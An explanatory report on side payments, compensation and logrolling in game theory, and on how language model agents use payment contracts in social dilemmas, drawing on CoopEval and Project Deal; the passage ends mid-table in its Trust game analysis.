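# Do language model agents understand side payments and compensation in bargaining?

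## What are side payments, compensation and logrolling?

A side payment is a transfer of money, points or goods by which one party changes what another will agree to or do. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives the example of governments subsidising firms that cut greenhouse-gas emissions. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) describes a similar case, in which a donor promises to match what other people give to a public radio station. Compensation is a side payment that covers a loss the other party would suffer from an action or a deal. In logrolling, each party gives way on an issue it values less in return for a gain on an issue it values more, which has much the same effect without a transfer. Any of these can make possible a deal that would otherwise fail because one party would lose by it.

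Economists developed these ideas with people, firms and states in mind, but software now bargains too. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a language model agent as a model that works towards a goal, usually one that a user states in plain language, with tools such as memory and a web browser. Such agents work with "little to no human oversight", according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

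In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, tested such agents in a small real market. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and their agents then haggled in the office chat system without anyone intervening. In the run whose deals the employees carried out by exchanging goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. This shows that agents can agree on a price, but a sale includes a payment from the start. It may be much harder to notice that an arrangement nobody is discussing would work if one side paid the other.

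### The terms of a deal

One negotiation in Project Deal can introduce most of the vocabulary. An agent asked $75 for a ten-year-old folding bike, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they agreed on $65. Suppose the bike was worth $30 to its owner and $90 to the buyer.

A fallback payoff is what a party gets if the parties reach no agreement. Here the owner would keep a bike worth $30 and the buyer would keep the money. Theorists sometimes write the fallback into the rules. In *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014), each player who proposes a deal also names a backup action, and the players carry out their backup actions if the proposals do not match. The surplus is the amount by which the parties' total payoff from a deal exceeds their total fallback payoff. For the bike it is $60, and a price of $65 gives $35 of that to the owner and $25 to the buyer. A different price would change how the $60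 is split but not the total.

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Selling the bike at any price from $30 to $90 is a Pareto improvement on not selling it. The Pareto frontier is the set of deals from which no further Pareto improvement is possible. A deal can be good for both sides without being on the frontier. Say the buyer would pay $15 to have the bike delivered and delivery would cost the owner $5. Then a sale at $65 without delivery is not on the frontier, because adding delivery for an extra $10 would leave each of them $5 better off.

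This arithmetic assumes transferable utility, meaning that value can pass between parties one for one, as money roughly does. If the buyer is poor and the owner rich, the buyer may lose more by paying a dollar than the owner gains by receiving it. Goods fit the assumption less well than money. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues point out in *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language model agents cooperate, that an item to which its owner is emotionally attached loses part of its value when it changes hands. Experimenters mostly avoid the problem by rewarding agents with points and telling them to maximise their points.

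Explaining the remaining two terms requires a game in which the players act separately. Tewolde and colleagues use a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. Compared with defecting, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. If both cooperate they get 2 points each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. This is a social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, although all would be better off if all cooperated than if all defected. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, since a player who switched alone would drop from 1 point to 0. If both cooperate, however, either player could go from 2 points to 3 by defecting, so mutual cooperation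 is not an equilibrium.

### A payment worked through

A footnote in *CoopEval* gives about the smallest example of a game in which a side payment can change the outcome. Player 1 has two actions, which we can call Help and Decline. Help gives payoffs of (0, 10) and Decline gives (1, 0), with player 1's payoff listed first. Without a side payment, player 1 chooses Decline because 1 is better than 0, so player 2 gets 0 instead of 10.

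Now suppose player 2 commits, before player 1 moves, to pay 5 if player 1 helps. Help then gives (5, 5) and Decline still gives (1, 0), so player 1 helps. Player 1 gets 5, an amount no action in the original game could produce.

There is nothing special about 5. With a payment of *p*, player 1 gets *p* instead of 1 and player 2 gets 10 − *p* instead of 0:

- player 1 gains *p* − 1, which is positive when *p* is more than 1;
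- player 2 gains 10 − *p*, which is positive when *p* is less than 10.

Any payment between 1 and 10 therefore leaves both players better off, and their gains add up to 9, the surplus. At exactly 1 or 10, one player is indifferent. Jackson and Wilkie give the general rule that if an action brings one party a benefit of *x* and the other a loss of *y*, with *x* larger than *y*, any payment between *y* and *x* is enough incentive.

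Which payment is fair is another matter, and efficiency is no help in deciding it, because every payment in the range leads to the same action and the same total of 10. A payment of 5 gives the players equal payoffs. A payment of 5.50 gives them equal *gains* over their fallback payoffs, which is not the same thing, since player 1 started with 1 and player 2 with nothing. Geffner and colleagues treat the division as a coordination problem, in which both players want an agreement but each favours a larger share of the surplus. They suggest settling it with a default rule, such as an equal split of the surplus or an allocation in proportion to what the players had to begin with. Applied to this game, the proportional rule would be hard on player 2, who began with zero and would have to hand over the whole 10. (For groups of three or more, theorists also use the core, the divisions that no subgroup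 could beat by leaving, and the Shapley value, which pays members their average marginal contribution.)

An offer of a side payment includes a condition as well as an amount. If player 2 handed over 5 at the start, player 1 could keep it, decline anyway and finish with 6. The payment in the footnote depends only on player 1's action. Player 2 also chooses an action in that game, and one of the options forfeits the 10. A player 2 who chose that option would still owe the 5 and would end at −5.

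The promise must also be binding. Once player 1 has helped, player 2 holds 10 and would rather keep it all than give up half. If player 1 expects this, they will refuse to help. Theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming that promises will be enforced. In *Transformations of normal form games by preplay offers for payments among players* (2012), an offer to pay for a named action is irrevocable once made. Jackson and Wilkie assume that a third party, such as a court, can observe what everyone did and enforce the offers. A payment contract is an agreement of this kind, enforced by the rules of the game, that moves payoffs between players depending on what they do.

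### Trades, gifts and threats

Logrolling requires at least two issues and parties who rank them differently, so it could not have helped in the game of Help and Decline, where there was only one issue to decide. For example, a buyer in a hurry might accept a shorter warranty in return for early delivery from a seller who has the stock ready but wants to avoid repairs. Both gain from the terms of the deal itself, without a separate transfer. Parties can therefore use logrolling even if they have no common currency or are not allowed to pay each other.

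Pruitt (1983), in *Achieving Integrative Agreements*, lists logrolling separately from "nonspecific compensation", in which one party gets what it wants and repays the other with something unrelated. Nonspecific compensation is another name for a side payment. The distinction is less clear when price is already one of the issues, since a buyer who pays more for a longer warranty is both trading one issue for another and making a payment. It seems most useful to speak of logrolling when the parties rearrange terms already under negotiation, and of a side payment when someone adds a transfer from outside those terms to make the deal acceptable.

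A gift differs from a side payment because the giver asks for nothing in return. In Project Deal, one agent offered a free day with its user's dog and wrote "This isn't a purchase", and another employee's agent accepted after a long discussion. If an agent in an experiment sends its partner points with no condition attached, it may be generous or confused, but it has not yet shown that it understands side payments.

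Payments to avert a threat are a difficult case because they do change what the other party does. If the earlier game had a third action, Harm, with payoffs (0, −8), player 1 would never choose it for its own sake, because Decline gives them a payoff of 1. If player 1 threatens Harm anyway and player 2 pays 3 to avoid it, the payoffs are (4, −3). Both players are better off than if the threat had been carried out. But compared with the (1, 0) they would have had without bargaining, player 1 gains 3 and player 2 loses 3, so there is no surplus. In Jackson and Wilkie's terms, the cost *y* of holding back is negative because player 1 is better off not doing harm, so there is no loss to compensate.

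Whether a payment is compensation or a response to a threat depends on what the recipient would have done if no payment had been on offer, which can in turn vary with who has a right to what. Lü (2025), in *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges*, describes a smoker and a non-smoker who share a space. If the non-smoker has a right to clean air, the smoker has to pay for permission to smoke, while if the smoker has a right to smoke, the non-smoker might pay the smoker to refrain. Either payment compensates the recipient for giving up something they wanted. But someone who smokes only to be paid to stop is making a threat, even though an onlooker would see the same payment.

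### Compensation paid, and compensation that could have been paid

If somebody orders player 1 to help without payment, the payoffs move from (1, 0) to (0, 10). The total rises from 1 to 10, but player 1 is worse off.

Economists have two standards for judging such a change. By the Pareto standard it is not an improvement, because somebody lost. The entry *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law describes a looser test, proposed by Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks in 1939, under which a change is desirable if those who gain *could* compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. Player 2 could easily spare more than 1 out of 10, so the order passes this test. Kaldor's own example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which helped people who bought bread and harmed landowners. He held that an economist need only show that full compensation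 would leave the rest of the community better off. He considered it a political question whether the landowners should actually receive anything.

The looser test has a technical flaw as well as a moral one. In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed that when compensation must be made in goods, and a change brings more of one good and less of another, both the change and its reversal can pass the test. This contradiction disappears when there is only one good, as in most experiments with points. Even then, compensation that could be paid may not actually be paid. The agents' combined score is the same for (0, 10) and (5, 5), so an experimenter who reports only that score leaves out the difference that matters most for judging whether agents understand compensation.

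### What "understanding" could mean

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the evidence for understanding in language models into behavioural, representational (what researchers can decode from a model's internal states) and mechanistic (what happens when they alter those states). It lists consciousness separately and notes there that self-reports are weak evidence. This report uses "understand" to describe behaviour and makes no claim about inner experience.

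Even so it covers at least five abilities, which the game of Help and Decline can illustrate:

1. Responding sensibly to an offered payment. Player 1 should accept 5 for helping and turn down half a point.
2. Seeing that the situation calls for a payment. Player 2 has to work out that player 1 will decline as things stand, and that the 10 is more than enough to change this.
3. Proposing a payment unprompted, when nobody has mentioned that transfers are possible.
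4. Setting its size and conditions: more than 1, less than 10, and due only if player 1 helps.
5. Honouring it. Player 2 pays up after the 10 has arrived, when keeping everything would be more profitable.

An agent may have some of these and lack others. A sixth, being able to *explain* side payments, is probably the least informative. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to define and then use 32 concepts from literature, psychology and game theory, including Pareto optimality. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time, but even when a model had defined a concept correctly, it failed 40% of the tasks that asked it to produce an example under given constraints. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do better, but there is no reason to expect that a model that can define a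 concept can always use it.

Most experiments test one or two of the five abilities, often because the design supplies the rest. An agent does not have to think of paying if the instructions mention it, or decide whether to keep a promise if the rules enforce it. For example, *CoopEval* asks each agent to draft a payment contract, lets the agents vote on the drafts and applies the winner automatically. This tests how well agents set terms and respond to them, but not whether they would have suggested paying or kept their word. Failures also need careful interpretation, because an agent that never offers to pay may have missed the opportunity or may have assumed that the rules did not allow it.

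## What can payments between players achieve in theory?

The usual starting point is an argument by the economist Ronald Coase in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). If it is clear who has the right to do what, and bargaining costs nothing, people whose activities harm one another can use payments to reach the outcome with the highest total value, whoever holds the right. Coase illustrated this with a farmer and a neighbour whose cattle stray onto the farmer's land and destroy crops.

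In Coase's example, two steers destroy $3 of crops a year and three destroy $6, so the third steer does $3 of damage. Suppose it earns its owner $2. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, the third steer loses money and the cattle-raiser keeps two steers. If the law does not, the farmer can offer the cattle-raiser between $2 and $3 to remove the third steer, and the cattle-raiser again keeps two. If the third steer earned $4 instead, it would stay in both cases. A liable owner could pay the $3 and still profit, while an owner who was not liable would want at least $4 to give it up, more than the $3 the farmer would save. The law therefore determines who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

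Some of these deals are easy to overlook. Coase also imagines a field that costs $10 to cultivate and yields a crop worth $12. If the cattle destroy $3 of the crop and their owner is liable, the farmer still makes $2. But the owner would gain by paying anything below $3 to have the field left empty, and the farmer would accept anything above $2. A bargainer who only haggled over the damages would miss the better deal, in which the owner pays the farmer not to plant.

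Coase's result requires clear legal rights. If nobody knows whether the cattle may roam, neither side has a clear right to sell to the other. Bargaining also has costs, and Coase called the assumption that it has none "very unrealistic". People have to find each other, explain their terms, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. When this costs more than the deal would gain, they make no deal, and the law *does* determine how many cattle there are. Factory smoke is a typical case, since it may affect thousands of people who would all have to take part. Lü recounts that Leonid Hurwicz showed that reaching the same outcome under either right also depends on an extra dollar being worth the same to a person however many they have.

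### A contract for the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from *CoopEval*, a lone defector gets 3 points and the cooperator 0. Suppose both players sign a payment contract under which anyone who defects alone pays *t* to the player who cooperated. The lone defector now gets 3 − *t* and the lone cooperator gets *t*. Each player can then reason as follows:

- if the other player cooperates, cooperating gives 2 and defecting gives 3 − *t*, so cooperating is better when *t* is more than 1;
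- if the other player defects, cooperating gives *t* and defecting gives 1, so cooperating is again better when *t* is more than 1.

Any *t* above 1 therefore makes cooperation dominant, meaning that it is the better choice whatever the other player does. At exactly 1 the players are indifferent. With *t* = 2 the payoffs are as follows, with player 1's listed first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
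|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

The contract doesn't change the total payoff in any cell, only how the players split it. A player who cooperates now gets 2 whatever the other does, so cooperating carries no risk. If both players act sensibly, the contract works perfectly and neither pays anything. An experimenter testing for understanding would therefore have to examine the contract's terms rather than count transfers.

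A much larger *t* would also work in theory, but with *t* = 10, a player who defected by mistake would end up with a payoff of −7. This is a reason to keep the penalty moderate when players are likely to make mistakes.

### When each player promises alone

The contract above binds both players because both signed it. Jackson and Wilkie ask what happens if each player instead makes binding promises separately, before the game, and the other cannot refuse them. Coase did not specify how the parties make their offers. He noticed that a cattle-raiser might enlarge the herd to be paid more for shrinking it, but he thought such preliminary manoeuvres did not affect the final outcome. Jackson and Wilkie found that manoeuvring can make the outcome inefficient, even when everyone knows all the payoffs and promises cost nothing to make or enforce.

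In their main example, two people can each contribute to a public good at a cost of 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each person, and the second another 3. If both contribute, they get 2 each, and if neither does, they get 0. If only one contributes, the contributor gets −1 and the other gets 4. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and payments seem at first to solve it. When one player contributes, the other gains 2 by withholding and costs the contributor 3, so each has reason to promise the other 2 for contributing. With both promises in place, it is an equilibrium for both to contribute.

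The trouble comes when we ask whether player 1 would actually make that promise, given that player 2 has made theirs.

1. Player 1 could instead promise player 2 slightly more than 1, say 1.10, for *every* contribution, including player 1's own.
2. Player 1 now does better by withholding. If player 2 contributes, player 1 gets 2.90 by withholding and 1.80 by contributing. If player 2 does not, player 1 gets 0 by withholding and −0.10 by contributing.
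3. Player 2 can see this coming. Against a player who withholds, contributing gives player 2 0.10 and withholding gives 0, so player 2 contributes.
4. Player 1 ends up with 2.90 instead of 2, and the total falls from 4 to 3.

Player 2 has the same temptation, so the pair of promises that would have solved the problem is not stable. Jackson and Wilkie's general test uses what they call a solo payoff, the most a player could secure if nobody else could make promises. A stable outcome must give each player at least their solo payoff, because a player who could get more by changing the game with promises would do so. Here each player's solo payoff is 3, so a stable outcome would have to yield at least 6 in total, but the highest total in the game is 4.

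Whether one-sided promises can achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma depends on the payoffs, although Tewolde and colleagues summarise the result as showing that they cannot. In their version, a player who defects while paying the other to cooperate has to hand over at least 1 of the 3 points, which leaves at most 2, the same as mutual cooperation. If each player promises to pay 2 whenever they defect alone, neither can gain by promising something else, and cooperation is an equilibrium. Cooperation is harder to achieve in Jackson and Wilkie's example because the second contribution is worth less than the first. If it had also been worth 4, two contributors would have got 3 each and player 1's trick would have gained nothing.

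A promise to pay another player can work as a threat. Geffner and colleagues give an example based on Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other. The total payoff is highest when player 1 swerves and player 2 goes straight, with payoffs of (1, 2). Player 1 promises player 2 a payment of 20 points if this happens. Swerving while player 2 goes straight would then leave player 1 with −19, which is worse than the −10 from a crash, so player 1 is certain to go straight. Player 2 therefore has to swerve, and player 1 never pays the 20 points. The payoffs are (2, 0), one point more for player 1 and two fewer for player 2 than in the outcome with the highest total.

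### Consent and small steps

Another of Geffner and colleagues' games shows a limit of one-sided promises. Two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, they get nothing. If both choose B, player 1 gets 10 and player 2 loses 3. If their choices differ, each loses 2. Both choosing B gives the highest total payoff, 7, but player 2 needs compensation of at least 3 to be no worse off than if both chose A.

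Player 1 has no reason to offer that much. Once player 2 expects player 1 to choose B, player 2 gets −3 from choosing B and −2 from choosing A. A promise of 1 is therefore enough to make B as good as A, and player 2 would finish with −2. So the payment needed to get someone to go along with a plan can be smaller than the payment needed to compensate them for it.

One fix is to require consent. In Geffner and colleagues' version, the players vote after making their promises, and any one player can void them all. Player 1 promises 6 if both choose B, which would give payoffs of (4, 3). If player 1 promises anything else, both players vote to void all promises and then choose A. Both prefer (4, 3) to (0, 0), so neither has a reason to depart from this plan. Geffner and colleagues consider such a veto unrealistic in general, because it lets players cancel each other's binding contracts. This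 seems less of a problem when the parties draft one contract together, since nobody expects an unsigned contract to bind.

Geffner and colleagues propose that players promise payments in small steps. In each round, the players may add promises up to a fixed cap, everyone sees them, and the process continues only if all agree. With a cap of 1, player 1 adds one point a round to what player 2 will receive if both choose B. The payoffs from B change from (10, −3) to (9, −2) after one round and reach (4, 3) after six. If anyone departs from the plan, the players stop promising and choose A. The cap keeps this punishment credible. Against an opponent who chooses A, a player gets 0 from A and −2 from B, and a single round's promise of 1 is too small to make B the better choice. They compare the process to disarmament talks, in which each side gives up its weapons gradually so that it is never defenceless.

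They prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, players using the method can reach any division of the highest total that leaves every player better off than in the original equilibrium. The proof doesn't guarantee that the players will do so, since they could fail to agree on a division or walk away early. But anyone can stop after the first small promises, so a failed attempt cannot leave them far from where they started.

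*CoopEval* also relies on consent, since the winning draft contract takes effect only if the agents accept it. Its Theorem 1 covers any game with a Nash equilibrium and another combination of actions that every player would prefer. In such a game, contracts can support the preferred payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium that does not rely on threats the players would be unwilling to carry out. The same is true of delegating decisions to a mediator, repeating the game with the same partner, and repeating it with new partners who can see a player's record, though the last two also require a high enough chance of another round. The proof again uses the threat of falling back to the original equilibrium, which all players do if anyone departs from the plan.

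The theorem does not rule out bad equilibria. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an equilibrium for everyone to reject the contract and defect. If one player is going to reject it, the other gains nothing by accepting. Two perfectly rational agents could therefore end up with 1 point each, even though accepting the contract would have given them 2 each. This was not the usual result in the experiments, where contracts recovered about 80% of the possible gain.

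### Who gets the surplus

Contracts can exclude the wasteful equilibria. In *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Haupt, Christoffersen and Damani (2024) study programs that learn by trial and error and can sign contracts with one another. One player proposes a contract, and the others accept or reject it. They prove that every subgame perfect equilibrium then gives the highest possible total payoff, because the proposer only has to offer the others as much as they would get by refusing. The proposer keeps the rest, so it does best when the total is as large as possible.

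In the Prisoner's Dilemma, player 1 could propose that player 2 pay them 1 point if both cooperate, and that a player who defects alone pay a fine of 3 points if it is player 2 or 2 points if it is player 1. Cooperation is then dominant for both, and the payoffs are (3, 1). The outcome is efficient, but player 1 gets the whole surplus because they had the right to make the proposal, while player 2 gets exactly what mutual defection would have given. Efficiency is guaranteed only when there is a single proposer, since inefficient equilibria can return with several.

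*Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers* (Kavner, 2026) extends these ideas to group decisions, using an example in which the division is just as lopsided. The transfers are "endogenous" because the agents choose them, instead of a designer fixing them in advance. Before a vote, agents can promise one another payments that are due only if a particular plan wins. In the example, five agents choose between a default and a new plan that needs everyone's support.

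| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Default** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| **New plan** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 17 |
| **New plan with payments** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 17 |

Without payments, three of the agents would lose under the new plan and would block it. Agent 5 promises them 2, 1 and 1, which exactly covers their losses, and the plan passes. Kavner shows that when every agent has a veto, there is always an arrangement like this one that achieves the highest total and that no group of agents can rearrange, through its own votes and promises, so that some of its members gain and none lose. This resembles the stability of the core. For voting rules without a veto, Kavner works out what a group would need to upset an outcome, but does not show that a stable outcome always exists.

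### When the parties know different things

Agent 5 could work out those payments only if it knew how much each of the others would lose. If the losses were private, agent 3 might claim to lose 3 instead of 1. Kavner mentions a related 1977 result by Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont, who showed that no general procedure can always choose the best plan, balance its payments and make honesty every agent's best policy.

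Payments can work even when players start out not knowing how profitable their options are, as long as nobody exploits that ignorance. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) considers an upstream firm that pollutes a downstream one over many rounds, when neither firm knows at first how profitable its own options are. If the downstream firm cannot pay, the upstream firm learns what is best for itself and ignores the harm, and their combined loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the downstream firm can offer a payment for a particular action in each round, it can learn which offers to make, and the firms' average combined profit approaches the maximum. The upstream firm in this model follows a learning rule that responds to the offers it receives, and does not pretend that cutting pollution costs more than it does. The paper also cites a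 Danish case in which farmers had the right to pollute and waterworks could pay them to stop. Coase's prediction failed there, partly because of strategic behaviour and unequal information.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this difficulty affects even the simplest sale. The buyer and seller each know only what the item is worth to themselves. Each value could fall anywhere in a range, and the two ranges overlap, so neither party can be certain that the buyer values the item more than the seller does. No set of bargaining rules can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer does value it more, if both parties take part voluntarily, both pursue their own interest and no outsider adds money.

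To see why, suppose the item is worth $60 to the buyer and $40 to the seller. The buyer will be honest about the $60 only if admitting a high value does not raise the price. One way to arrange this is to charge the buyer the seller's value, $40. Similarly, the seller will be honest about the $40 if they receive the buyer's value, $60. But then somebody has to supply the $20 difference. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no cleverer scheme can avoid a shortfall on average.

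Without a subsidy, buyers tend to offer less than the item is worth to them, and sellers tend to ask for more. Suppose each side's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. They name prices at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In one equilibrium, the buyer offers two thirds of their value plus $8.33, and the seller asks for two thirds of theirs plus $25. A buyer with a value of $60 then offers $48.33 and a seller with a value of $40 asks for $51.67, so they miss a deal that would have gained them $20 between them, even though neither has made a mistake. A higher offer would have saved this sale, but a buyer who routinely offered more would lose more by paying higher prices on other sales than they would gain from the extra deals.

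In this equilibrium the parties trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. They complete just over half of the worthwhile sales but obtain about 84% of the possible gains, because the sales they miss are the least valuable. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other rules would do better on average when values are spread in this way.

This changes what counts as a failure when experimenters test language model agents. If each agent sees only its own value, an agreement rate below 100% does not by itself show incompetence. A fair standard is what well-informed, self-interested bargainers could achieve under the same rules. Making negotiation nearly free, as some writers expect AI agents to do, would not remove the limit, because bargainers would still have an incentive to misstate their values. But some missed deals are still failures even when values are private.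 If the seller's value is always below $50 and the buyer's is always above it, both always gain from trading at a fixed price of $50. The theorem also does not apply when both agents can see all the payoffs, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma above.

A very high agreement rate can also be misleading. Two agents that told each other their true values and split the difference would complete every worthwhile sale. They would exceed the theoretical limit because they were not bargaining selfishly, but either would do badly against a counterpart that shaded its offers.

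## Do models use payments when the rules provide for them?

When a game's rules include binding payments, recent language models usually manage to use them. Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts between language model agents as early as 2023 in *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas*. The most detailed results come from *CoopEval*, in which Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts with other arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish agents.

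### Drafting, voting and signing

The experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and its older GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in two versions, one that reasons before answering and one that does not. These six agents played four social dilemmas:

- The Prisoner's Dilemma has the payoffs described above: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 if only one player defects.
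- In the public goods game, three players each keep 1 point or contribute it. The game multiplies the contributions by 1.5 and shares them equally, so a contributor gives up 1 point and gets half a point back. Everyone ends with 1.5 if all contribute and with 1 if nobody does.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players get that amount. Otherwise the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2. Naming 5 together pays 5 each, but either player could get 6 by naming 4, and this temptation to undercut leads all the way down to 2.
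- In the Trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with the other, who decides whether to share the return.

Tewolde and colleagues told each agent to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral labels such as A0 and A1. They ran the games three times with every combination of models and collected more than 50,000 decisions across all the arrangements.

A game with contracts has four steps.

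1. Each agent drafts a contract, which consists of one whole number for each action. A positive number is the amount that a player who takes the action receives from the others. A negative number is the amount that such a player pays them.
2. All agents see the drafts and vote for as many as they like. The draft with the most votes wins, and chance breaks ties.
3. Each agent decides whether to sign the winning draft, which takes effect only if everyone signs.
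4. The agents play the game. The prompt repeats the contract's terms and reminds them to take it into account, and the program applies the payments.

Suppose the winning draft for the Prisoner's Dilemma sets payments of +1 for cooperating and −1 for defecting. A player who defects alone pays the cooperator 2 points, 1 as the penalty for defecting and 1 as the reward for cooperating. If both cooperate, each owes the other 1 and the payments cancel. Only the gap between the two numbers matters, so a draft of +2 and 0 would have the same effect.

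### How well contracts worked

To compare games with different payoffs, Tewolde and colleagues rescale the results so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The table gives the average over all six models, with single-game figures converted to the same scale.

| | No mechanism | Repetition | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
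| **Public goods** | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| **Traveler's Dilemma** | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| **Trust game** | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| **All four** | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Under repetition, an agent keeps the same partner for many rounds. The mediator is a program that chooses moves for any agent that delegates to it, following a plan the agents know in advance. Tewolde and colleagues also tried changing partners at random each round and showing agents their current partner's recent record. This worked much less well (0.32, or 0.23 when the record also covered the partner's past partners).

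Without a mechanism (first column), the recent models nearly always defected, and only GPT-4o cooperated regularly. A general willingness to cooperate therefore does not explain the recent models' cooperation in the games with contracts (last column). Their written reasoning fits this. When GPT-5.2 sorted the agents' reasons into categories, the most common were maximising the agent's own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy, while concern about inequality hardly ever appeared. The agents seem to have cooperated because the contract made cooperation more profitable for them.

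Much of the overall lead of contracts comes from the public goods game, where three agents have to cooperate at once. In the Trust game, the only one where players have different roles, repetition did clearly better than contracts, and a mediator did about as well as contracts.

In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts did well because they state the changed incentives explicitly, whereas an agent given its partner's history has to work out what that history implies. Tewolde also cautions that the result may depend on the voting step, which leaves the agents with a single contract to consider. If they had to choose among several similar drafts, they could easily fail to agree on one.

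Weaker models did worse with contracts than with repetition in a fifth game, the Stag Hunt. In this game, cooperating is already a player's best choice if their partner cooperates, and mutual cooperation gives each player 5 points. GPT-4o and Qwen averaged 4.4 and 4.9 points with repetition but only 3.5 each with contracts. Tewolde and colleagues take this as a sign that contracts may be too complicated for less capable models.

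### How a model can score above 1

The average score was 0.80, but scores differed widely between models. Gemini 3 Flash scored 1.14 without reasoning and 1.06 with it. GPT-5.2 scored 0.83, Qwen 0.78, Claude 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45.

A score above 1 means that an agent got more than it would have if everyone had cooperated. Since full cooperation gives the highest total in each of the four games, the extra points must have come from other players. One sample contract in the paper's appendix gives 18 points for one action and charges 3 for the other, a gap of 21. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defected alone under those terms would get −18 and the partner 21. These convert to −19 and 20 on the 0-to-1 scale, so one such game could outweigh many ordinary ones.

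GPT-4o made mistakes of this kind. The agents give a probability for each action instead of choosing one directly, and GPT-4o sometimes recognised the best action but still spread its probabilities to "stay unpredictable". When the penalty for defecting is large, even a small chance of defecting is expensive, and the partner receives the money.

Claude's low score comes from the public goods game; in the other three games it scored between 0.81 and 0.89. It averaged 0.85 points in the public goods game, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed. Its margin of error was far wider than any other model's, so a few extreme outcomes probably account for most of the loss. Qwen averaged 1.78 points in the same game, more than the 1.50 each player gets under full cooperation. The average across all models was 1.44, so the agents created nearly all the value they could, and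 the contracts then moved a good part of Claude's share to others.

Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. It isn't obvious how niceness could cause such large losses, because a contract that rewards contributing never makes a contributor pay more than they receive. One possibility is that Claude accepted a contract with reversed payment signs, which charges players for contributing, and contributed anyway.

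Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which models that earn more become more common. As the error-prone models became rarer, Claude's score rose to 0.80, while Gemini without reasoning fell by 0.14 to 1.00. That extra 0.14 therefore seems to have come from its partners' mistakes. An agent's earnings are a poor measure of how well it understands payments, because they depend on how often its partners make mistakes and how heavily the contract penalizes them.

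### What the agents wrote into their contracts

The drafts are more direct evidence because a single model wrote each one. Tewolde and colleagues checked whether a draft would make cooperation weakly dominant, meaning never worse for a player than the alternatives and sometimes better. They also checked whether it would meet the less demanding condition that universal cooperation be a Nash equilibrium.

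In the public goods game, 94% of drafts made cooperation weakly dominant. This is the easiest case because a player loses a net half point by contributing, so any gap of 1 or more in the right direction is enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the figure was 81%, and nearly all of the shortfall came from Qwen, whose drafts made cooperation an equilibrium but not weakly dominant. That happens only when the gap is exactly 1, which is what a player gains by defecting in this game. Qwen apparently found the right amount but added no margin, so its contracts left players indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

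Claude's drafts tended to fall short in a similar way in the Traveler's Dilemma. The contract only has to favour 5 over 4 by 1 point for both players naming 5 to be an equilibrium. It has to favour 5 over 4 by 2 points, and over the lower numbers by 3, to make 5 the best choice whatever the other player names.

The Trust game caused the most trouble. Claude's drafts succeeded 83% of the time, but the other models managed only 50% to 67%.

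In this game, player 1 has already put $1 into player 2's business and decides whether to add another $4. The business quadruples whatever it receives. Player 2, without seeing player 1's decision, either splits the return equally or keeps it all. If player 1 adds the $4, the return is $20, so sharing gives (10, 10) and keeping gives (0, 20). If player 1 holds back, sharing gives (6, 2) and keeping gives (4, 4). Player 2 always earns more by keeping it all. Player 1 can foresee this and holds back, so both end up with $4.

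The next case adds a contract in which the number for the cooperative action (investing or sharing) is *g* points higher than the number for the other action.

| | Player 2 shares | Player 2 keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 invests** | 10, 10 | 0 + *g*, 20 − *g* |
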